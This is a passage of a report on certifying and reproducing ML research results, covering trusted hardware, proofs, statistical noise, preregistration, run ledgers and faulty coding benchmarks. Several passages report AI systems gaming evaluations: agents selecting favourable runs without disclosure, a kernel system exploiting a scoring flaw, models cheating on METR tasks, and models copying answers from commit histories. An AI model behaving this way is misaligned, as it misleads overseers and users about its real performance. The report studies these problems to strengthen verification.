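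Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate doesn't guarantee a model's provenance. Suppose the laboratory secretly trained method A's model for twice as long as method B's. zkLLMPoT could correctly certify that A's model has the lower loss on new texts, and the reader would wrongly credit method A. A step-by-step proof would reveal the extra training, but it would verify even if both models were useless, so the claim that A beats B needs both kinds of proof.

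The auditor can also use zkLLMPoT to look for traces of particular training data. An unusually low loss on a text is a common sign that the model has memorized it, so the auditor could include questions from a public benchmark among the test texts. A low loss on a question would be reason to suspect the model trained on it, though easy or widely quoted questions can have a low loss too.

### Trusted execution environments

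A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine. A laboratory could use one to certify a test score in five steps:

1. The processor loads the testing program and hashes it. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The program loads the model and the test questions, and hashes both.
3. It runs the test and calculates the score.
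4. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the other two hashes, the score and a random number from the verifier, which prevents the laboratory from reusing an old statement. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program, model and questions that the laboratory declared.

The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is fair, so someone has to read the code. A program that counted every blank answer from model A as correct would also produce a valid signature.

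*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks this way, so that developers don't have to reveal a proprietary model and auditors don't have to reveal sensitive data. Because the verifier can keep the test questions secret, it is harder for the laboratory to train on them.

The main advantage of trusted hardware is speed. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on an NVIDIA H100, so a one-hour test would take about 72 minutes. The same test would take about two days with a proof 41 to 50 times as slow as inference. The protected program can also use the model's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whereas most zero-knowledge systems need a version of the model that uses whole numbers.

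Trusted hardware can also help certify training. Xia and colleagues describe a system by Jin and colleagues (2026) that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later re-runs a random sample of the computation in a trusted execution environment. Training takes 11% to 36% longer with this system. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it must store 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples.

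In return, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer made a design mistake or lost control of its keys, a false statement could carry a valid signature. Anyone who extracts the signing key from a single chip can certify any score for any model until the manufacturer revokes that key. Wang adds that trusted execution environments have limited memory and remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. According to Guo and colleagues, only certain NVIDIA GPUs offer such protection, and providers that use other chips would need an expensive redesign.

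Physical security matters even more when a laboratory certifies its own test, because the laboratory owns the machine and can open it. *Attestable Audits* cites the BadRAM attack, which makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location so that an attacker can reach protected data through the second. A verifier can reduce this danger by having the test run in a data centre that the laboratory doesn't control. In a dispute between governments, one side might suspect the chipmaker, so a cryptographic proof is the safer choice even at 50 times the cost.

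### What the certificate has to fix

A test score can be misleading even if the answers really came from the claimed model, so the certificate has to cover everything the laboratory could otherwise change without invalidating the proof.

| What to fix | What the laboratory could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The model, by its commitment | Test one checkpoint and publish another |
| The complete list of questions | Leave out those the model got wrong |
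| The full prompt, including instructions and worked examples | Give A more help than B |
| The sampling settings and random seed | Draw several answers and keep the best |
| The number format | Prove a version of the model that behaves differently |
| The scoring code | Mark A's answers more generously |
| The identity of this particular test | Reuse a proof from another test |

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, tested which substitutions an ordinary proof of inference fails to detect. They studied reward models, which score another model's answers. An ordinary proof stopped anyone from altering the score or the proof itself. But it remained valid when they swapped the request, the model commitment, the numerical settings, the verification program or the order of the steps, or presented an old proof as new, because the statement being proved included none of these. When the researchers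 added them to the statement, the verifier rejected all six substitutions.

Even their improved system doesn't cover the first stage of the computation, in which a program splits the text into tokens and converts them into numbers. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the model received the published question, and a laboratory could feed the model an easier version. Liang and colleagues partly fix this by making the auditor's tokens a public input, but someone still has to check that these tokens match the text.

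The number format can affect a test score as much as cheating can. Liao, Xi and colleagues proved a whole-number version of a reward model with 1 billion parameters, using texts of 512 tokens, and it chose a different answer from the original in 7 of 200 comparisons. The same rate on a 1,000-question test would change 35 results, nearly three times A's lead of 12. Changes in both directions would partly cancel out, but the laboratory should publish the score of the version it proved.

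Sampling settings matter because most models choose among likely tokens at random. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If the laboratory can draw five answers and keep the best, it gets a correct one 99% of the time, and each of the five has a valid proof. *Sable* can include the random choice in the proof with no measurable increase in proving time. As in training, the laboratory shouldn't choose the random seed itself.

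If the laboratory publishes the answers, the scoring code is the easiest part to check, because the verifier can run it again. Checking takes more work when another model marks the answers, because its verdicts also need proofs. Liao, Xi and colleagues needed 50 to 206 seconds per verdict, depending on the size of the reward model and the length of the text, so 1,000 verdicts would take 14 to 57 hours. Re-running the code doesn't correct a faulty answer key.

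The served model should also be the one the laboratory tested. For an open-weight model, anyone can hash the published file and compare it with the certificate. Users of an online service never see the weights, so the provider has to prove that at least a sample of its answers came from the weights committed to in the test certificate. The systems in *NanoZK* and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) tie their proofs to weights the provider has already committed to. However, a provider could keep the same weights and still change how the model behaves by adding hidden instructions to every prompt. To rule that out, the test certificate has to include any instructions used in the test, and the proofs for served answers have to show that the provider still uses the same instructions.

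## Chance and unreported runs behind a certified result

Suppose the laboratory has proved every training step of both models and both test scores, 61.2% for the model trained with method A and 60.0% for the model trained with B. Even if the test is valid and the comparison fair, A's lead of 1.2 points could still be due to chance or to the laboratory leaving some runs unreported.

### How much of the lead could be chance

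The 1,000 questions are a sample of those the test could have asked, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 1.5 points for each model. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.54² + 1.55²), about 2.2 points. The lead of 1.2 points is then about half a standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in one direction or the other, 58% of the time.

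But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the lead. If the models disagree on m questions and neither is really better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the standard error of the lead is √m questions.

| Questions on which the models disagree | Standard error of the lead | Lead of 12 questions, in standard errors | Chance of such a gap between equally good models |
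|---|---|---|---|
| 478 (expected if the answers were independent) | 22 questions | 0.5 | 58% |
| 240 | 15 questions | 0.8 | 44% |
| 36 | 6 questions | 2.0 | 5% |

The middle row is the most typical. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, here 1.5 points. If that holds here, the laboratory would need about 6,700 questions for a lead of 1.2 points to reach two standard errors. Models that differ only in one detail of their training may disagree less often. The reader can count the disagreements only if the certificate covers each answer, not just the two totals.

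If the models' answers vary randomly, averaging several answers to each question also reduces the error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sida Wang found that the scores of two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pairing the scores by question reduced this to 8 points, and averaging as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions.

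Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates them by 40% to 60%.

### Variation between training runs

The calculation so far concerns two particular models, but the research claim is about methods. Retraining with A from a different random seed would give a different model with a different score. Suppose such scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on this test. The difference between two runs of the same method then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85 points, and the two runs differ by at least 1.2 points about 16% of the time. A reader can't estimate this variation from certificates for only one run of each method.

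For scores averaged over many tasks, measured variation is often smaller than 0.6. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the three runs differed only in the data for the last 10% of training.

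Scores on single tests are less stable. In the same 3-billion-parameter experiment, the training change being studied lowered a grammar test score by 0.3 points with one seed and raised it by 0.9 with another. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs of smaller models, found mostly consistent behaviour, with a few outlier runs.

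Fine-tuning results can vary much more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and tested the models on 1,000 questions. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions, and the paper concludes that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9.

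When a model acts as an agent, its score also varies between runs of the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of software repair tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted.

The obvious solution is to repeat both methods with several seeds, preferably the same seeds for both. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, when the researchers compared models with the same seed, the gains in the average score were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Noisier systems need many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling two coding agents apart on one task takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

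Certifying a training run takes computing time that a laboratory could use to repeat the run. At the speed of the Open-1B software, it could make six ordinary runs in the computing time of one certified run. A reader who already trusts the laboratory would learn more from the six ordinary runs.

### Picking the best run

Repetition helps only if the laboratory reports all the runs. If it trains 20 models with A and publishes the best, the expected score is

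average + 1.87 × standard deviation

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best run beats the average by about 1.1 points, nearly the whole of A's lead. If A and B are equally good and the laboratory compares the best of 20 A runs with a single B run, A will lead by 1.2 points or more about 45% of the time.

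The laboratory can also try 20 different ideas and publish the one that works. If none has any real effect and the laboratory tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results on new tasks for three changes to a small coding agent that had come out ahead in their first trials. Two of the changes lowered performance, by 0.35 and 0.39 points. The third raised it by 4.10 points, but that gain did not pass the statistical test.

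The certificate for the published run is equally valid in all these cases, because nothing in its chain refers to the other 19 runs. Checking more steps, or replacing replay with a zero-knowledge proof, doesn't change this.

AI agents that run experiments make selection easier. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in an evaluation by Owen made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed the selection. After Owen removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. By contrast, agents in the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that agents refused to select results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. A reader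 therefore can't assume that an agent has reported its results without selection.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators use the votes to calculate each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and could keep the scores of the weaker ones private. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for vision.

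To see how much a company could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

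Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It added that any developer may test variants, and that the scores of the two identical copies are within each other's margin of error.

That last point doesn't answer the objection, because picking the higher of two noisy scores is how a company would benefit from the noise. The point about new votes is stronger. Votes cast after a company has picked its variant can't have influenced the choice, so a lucky score falls back towards its true value. LMArena now marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after the release (*Leaderboard Policy*, 2025). Companies can still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw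 models. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, objected to Arena's first reply because the unpublished scores would have helped outsiders judge how well a company builds models.

New votes correspond to testing the best of the 20 A models on new questions. This removes the luck in the test score but not the luck in training. The chosen model may really be better than most models trained with A, so its new score can be accurate and still make the method look better than it is. To judge the method, the reader needs the other 19 scores or a new training run.

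### Registering the plan in advance

Before training, the laboratory can publish its hypothesis, the number of runs, the test and the analysis. Readers can then tell if it planned ten runs and reported only three, provided the plan has a trustworthy date and someone compares it with the finished paper. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't currently require such registration. Even a laboratory that registers a plan and means to follow it may fail to enforce it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that its team wrote a program to enforce the registered plan, then found no evidence that the program had ever run.

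A laboratory can register 20 plans and write up only the one that succeeds. A journal can prevent this by accepting a study based on its plan, before any results exist, and publishing it whatever the outcome.

Unregistered pilot runs are harder to prevent, and exact reproducibility makes them more useful to a cheater. The laboratory could secretly train 20 models, find that seed 17 gives the best score, and register a single run with seed 17. If training is bitwise reproducible, the registered run will give the same score. The seeds should therefore come from a public source of randomness after registration.

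Random seeds don't prevent the laboratory from using pilot runs to pick the learning rate or benchmark that favours A. A pilot with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data takes about 1% of the full run's computation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many such choices, including switching model versions after seeing the first results. For experiments that use existing language models, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the final test for a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model in advance, and prompts tuned to one model often fail to produce the desired result on another. The plan has to define precisely which new model will qualify, or the researchers can pick whichever new model gives the result they want.

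### A ledger of every run

A ledger records the runs a laboratory actually made, not just those it planned. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that an observer program monitor each run and an independent service sign the record. The service also counts every run made under the observer, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final record gives the number of runs made and the number kept. A reader can use that count to set a stricter significance threshold. For 20 tests, a simple correction is to require each to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%.

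Automated research systems already keep such records. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a search for financial patterns in which a hash-chained ledger records every trial, crash and use of the held-out data. The ledgers published with *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) mark each trial as kept, discarded or failed. By contrast, *Position* (2026) proposes that researchers submit logs only for the experiments behind a paper's claims, so readers would not see the other experiments.

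Even a hash-chained ledger can't reveal a run that was never recorded in it. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their observer misses runs made outside it, and that a modified operating system can give it false information. If a laboratory rented a few GPUs under another name, made its 20 runs there, and repeated the best one under the observer, the ledger would show one run and no failures.

Where there is no ledger, outsiders can sometimes estimate how selective a report is. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse the same immigration data in many defensible ways, then checked where the conclusions of 42 human teams fell among the agents' results. Of the human analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of that distribution, so extreme results were more common than a random choice of methods would produce. This method works when an analysis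 takes minutes, but few outsiders could afford to repeat a training run hundreds of times.

### Accounting for all the computation

Hidden runs use chip time, so a verifier could require a laboratory to account for all of its chip time. If the verifier knows the total, the laboratory can account for it only by disclosing every certificate, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. The laboratory must also account for idle time, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes having a security processor confirm.

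In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit describes how governments could do this for very large training runs:

1. Each chip's firmware pauses at random moments and saves a hash of the weights in its memory.
2. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, and must be able to show which run produced any saved weights.
3. Governments maintain a directory of who owns which chip, starting at the few factories that make them.
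4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and for weights that match no declared run.

For an owner of 1,000 chips, 243 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3. Catching smaller runs takes far more inspections. By Shavit's formula, catching a run the size of Open-1B among 1,000 chips would take about 1,600 inspections a month, which is more than one per chip.

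Adding up chip time has the same problem. With ordinary software, a run like Open-1B would take about 200 GPU-days, so 19 hidden runs would take 3,800. A laboratory with 48 GPUs has about 17,500 GPU-days a year and would have to explain a gap of 22%. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, 3,800 GPU-days is 0.13% of a single month, and its records of chip time are unlikely to be accurate enough to show a gap that small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and that a developer could hide other work in this extra computation.

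Some chips would also be outside the system. Shavit lists consumer GPUs, chips sold before the security features existed, and chips exempted for teaching or small-scale research. These are enough to train many 1-billion-parameter models. Shavit also says that companies could voluntarily publish hashed records of their large runs, but that this wouldn't prove they had trained nothing else.

### Tests on data the researcher can't see

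Another approach leaves the early runs unrestricted and controls the final test. *STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) divides a dataset into an open part for exploration and an encrypted part for confirmation. Researchers can compute on the encrypted part without reading it, but to see a result they need several independent servers, each holding part of the key, to decrypt it together. The servers add the result to a public log, so nobody can run a test on the encrypted data in secret.

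Anyone can use the log to apply a rule called α-investing, which gives the researchers a budget for false positives. Each test's threshold depends on the remaining budget, which grows after a success and shrinks after a failure. The table follows an example from the paper, recalculated without rounding.

| Test | Budget before | Threshold | p-value | Outcome | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
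| 1 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.0012 | Passes | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.2331 | Fails | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.0049 | Passes | 0.028 |

With these settings, each failure uses up three quarters of the remaining budget. After five failures in a row, a sixth test would need a p-value below 0.00004, so trying 20 ideas until one works is no longer a promising strategy.

Tests on datasets of up to 10,000 rows took between a few seconds and about nine minutes. The system supports four common statistical tests, including the t-test, which compares two averages.

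STAR assumes that the data owner doesn't collude with the researchers, because an owner can run any test on the data before encrypting it. In our example, the laboratory produces the data itself by training the models and collecting their answers, so encrypting the answers afterwards would not prevent this. An outside body would have to hold the test questions, run each submitted model and log every score, including any the laboratory wanted to withdraw.

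Even then, the laboratory could train 20 models, compare them on public questions and submit only the best. The log would accurately record a single test, but the model tested would be unusually good. To prevent this, the outside body could also wait until the laboratory has finalized its code, then draw the random seeds and have new models trained with both methods.

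## How a correctly executed experiment can support a false conclusion

Suppose an outside body draws fresh seeds, trains several new models with each method and logs every score, and method A still leads by 1.2 points. Chance and selective reporting are then unlikely explanations. But a flaw in the experiment's design affects every run in the same way, so A's lead can be repeatable even if A isn't the better method.

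### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and companies long used it as a standard test of coding models. Each problem gives the model a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

OpenAI created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and later examined the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't give. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another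 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem covered three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description mentioned only one of them.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. A difference of a point or two between leading models could therefore depend on which model's solutions happened to match what the tests required.

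OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for closer review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, gives 15% to 24%, but it counts only tasks that a model can't fairly solve, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

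The best score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, and the engineers counted only 482. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answers may explain others. A proof of inference would be valid for all of these passes.

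If 300 of the 1,000 questions in our laboratory's test were faulty, A's lead of 12 questions could come entirely from them. A reader with the individual answers can check this by removing the faulty questions and recounting.

### Scoring that rewards the wrong thing

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that run on NVIDIA GPUs. The company reported that many of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions. Within days, a user who timed one of the kernels found it about three times slower than the standard version.

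Sakana then published a correction. Its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. The evaluation program first computed the right answer, and a kernel could then receive the memory that still held that answer. A kernel that did almost no work could therefore look correct and extremely fast.

The company hadn't made up any of these speeds. A certificate would have confirmed that the evaluation program ran on these kernels and produced these figures, and anyone who re-ran the program would probably have got similar ones. Separate timing code was needed to expose the mistake. The risk is greatest when a system makes thousands of attempts against the same scoring program, because the search keeps whatever scores well, including attempts that exploit flaws in the program.

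Even without a bug, the rule for counting successes can determine the result. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR obtained 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

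Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, solves three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%, is therefore below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the horizon by a large amount.

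METR doesn't consider its three figures robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Certificates for every attempt would support all three figures equally well. A laboratory that chose the rule after seeing the results could raise its figure more than twentyfold without changing any answers, so the registered plan should include the rule.

### Baselines with less tuning

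Suppose the laboratory tries ten learning rates for method A, finds that 0.0003 works best, and trains method B at the same rate. A scores 61.2% and B scores 60.0%. B would have scored 61.5% at 0.0001, but the laboratory didn't try that rate. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and new questions would give A roughly the same lead, because A is better than B at 0.0003.

The certificate correctly records the learning rates for A and B. A complete ledger would also show that A had ten tuning runs and B had none, but a reader would still have to notice the imbalance and judge whether it matters.

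A dispute over a method called min-p is partly about how a correctly executed experiment can support a false conclusion. When a language model generates text, min-p discards every possible next token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top probability of 0.5, it discards every token below 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that this produced better and more varied text than older rules, and the conference ICLR 2025 selected their paper for an oral presentation, as it did for roughly the top 1% of submissions. Schaeffer (2026) calls all four of the paper's lines of evidence deeply flawed.

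One of the four was a set of benchmark scores. In *Turning Down the Heat* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues tried many more settings for each rule and found that min-p didn't beat the older rules when every rule had the same number of settings to choose from. Schaeffer is a party to the dispute, but the objection applies even if every benchmark score in the original paper is genuine. *Position*, a 2025 proposal for a conference track devoted to refutations, lists several other celebrated papers that researchers have contested, including one that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

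### Leaks that a hash query doesn't find

The data queries of Liu and Sharma use a rolling hash, which is cheap to compute for every passage in a long text. Suppose the tokens have the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, and a passage is three tokens long. The program reads the first passage as 314 and stores its remainder modulo 101, which is 11. To get the next passage, it drops the 3, shifts the rest and adds the new token:

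(314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141

The remainder is now 40. Changing the first passage to 3, 2, 4 gives 21 instead of 11, which is why a query misses a paraphrased test question.

Text can leak an answer without paraphrasing the question. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which is in the published release notes. A hash query for the problem or its tests would not have flagged those notes, which are ordinary documentation.

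Other leaks were word for word. OpenAI tested what three models had memorized by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns on each problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original fix exactly. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one problem's identifier, reproduced details of the problem along with its solution. If the developers' training records were available, a hash query could find the source of memorized text like this.

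A model can also find the answers during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from the commit history or the web, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

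If the 63% applies to the whole test, the model looked up answers worth about 55 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look them up. It could probably have solved about three quarters of those problems unaided. Looking up an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill, although 14 points is still more than ten times A's lead. A record of the training data would not reveal this kind of leak, so the test certificate would have to specify which files and websites the model could reach.

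### Papers that describe a different experiment

A certificate covers the program that ran, but most readers rely on the paper's description of that program. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial, so most of the discrepancies are probably real.

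*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that SAI, a company that reviews research with AI agents, found a discrepancy in a paper that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation. The paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the published checkpoint the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as much. A training certificate would help by establishing which parameters changed, but someone would still have to compare it with the paper.

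A certificate is even less able to catch mistakes in formulas and proofs. 程 also describes a GPT-5-based system that flagged errors in published papers. More than half of the errors were mathematical, and about 31% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one error that might affect how readers interpret the results.

### Claims wider than the experiment

A fair comparison on a sound test supports conclusions only about the conditions it used. Our laboratory trained models with 1 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 questions, but the claim "A beats B" omits both limits. As with training in int8, a method can perform better under the certified conditions and worse under the ones that matter to readers.

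An example comes from the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, a contest in which people used coding agents to repeat results from that year's conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* lists the confirmed faults, which include experiments that stopped before counterexamples to the claim had time to appear.

The other case was a mathematical claim about a range of values that included its end point, 2/3. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who was provisionally second in the contest, compared two attempts to test it. One participant tried 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 and reported that the claim held, attributing a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3, at 60 different widths, and the claim failed. Both records can be accurate, because the claim may well be true inside the range and false at its end point. In that case, the paper stated it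 slightly too broadly.

### What the ICML logbooks establish

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran the contest for 19 days in July and August 2026. The 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks, which record the commands, output and findings of attempts to repeat a paper. They covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 individual claims. Abid reports the following results, in categories that overlap:

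| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

These figures don't measure the share of ICML papers that are right, because participants chose which papers to repeat and an automated judge, the language model GLM-5.2, decided whether each logbook supported its verdicts. In a recount, the commenter on ProCreations' post found 405 claims with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. Such conflicts don't necessarily mean the judge made a mistake, since the two logbooks on the value 2/3 contained different evidence. But a reader who saw only one of those logbooks would think the question settled, even though a verdict applies to only one attempt.

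Human checking was limited. The organizers reviewed the winning logbooks themselves, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Abid adds that later review overturned some claimed falsifications, and that some authors the project contacted confirmed faults and began to correct them.

Money also limited the experiments. Hugging Face gave $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report on SAI's audit, puts the median cost of fully reproducing an audited paper at about $8,900, and says the cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* therefore allowed participants to run "toy" experiments when larger ones weren't feasible, provided they labelled them. A failure at toy scale may mean that the paper is wrong, or only that the effect needs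 a larger model or more data.

Some small experiments didn't test the claim. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, took a paper about running language models on long texts and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems, twice each. The model got 30% right. The log clearly records what the participant did and correctly labels the work as toy scale, but it contains no evidence about long texts.

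Stricter rules can reduce this problem. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, turned each of a paper's claims into a target and required recorded evidence before the agent could finish. In twelve runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 targets, according to the summary in *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*. But the agents sometimes divided the same paper into different targets on different runs. A statement such as "80% of the claims reproduced" therefore depends on who listed the claims.

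SAI's audit had a larger budget per paper but worse results. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 papers. 程 gives the total as 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, while 机器之心 gives it as 105 completed reproductions. Many of the failures came from missing files, broken software dependencies or incomplete instructions. Four papers relied on models that were no longer available. Such failures leave a claim unsupported but don't show that it is false.

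### Three kinds of repetition

People use "reproducible" to mean at least three things. Re-execution means running the original code on the original data again, and its strictest form is bit-for-bit replay of a certified run. Independent reproduction means that another team rebuilds the experiment from the paper's description with its own code. Testing under new conditions means deliberately changing something, such as the data, the benchmark or the model size.

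| Fault in the original experiment | Re-execution | Independent reproduction | Test under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test rejects correct answers | Repeats the fault | Repeats it if the team uses the same test | Can expose it with another test |
| The model exploits the scoring code | Repeats the fault | Can expose it, because the team writes its own scoring code | Can expose it if the scoring changes |
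| The baseline had less tuning | Repeats the fault | Can expose it if the team tunes both methods | Can expose it if the team tunes both methods |
| The test questions leaked | Repeats the fault | Can expose it if the team collects its own training data | Can expose it with new questions |
| The paper misdescribes the code | Can expose it if someone compares the two | Can expose it, because the results are likely to differ | May leave the cause unclear |
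| The claim is too broad | Repeats the fault | Repeats the fault | Can expose it |

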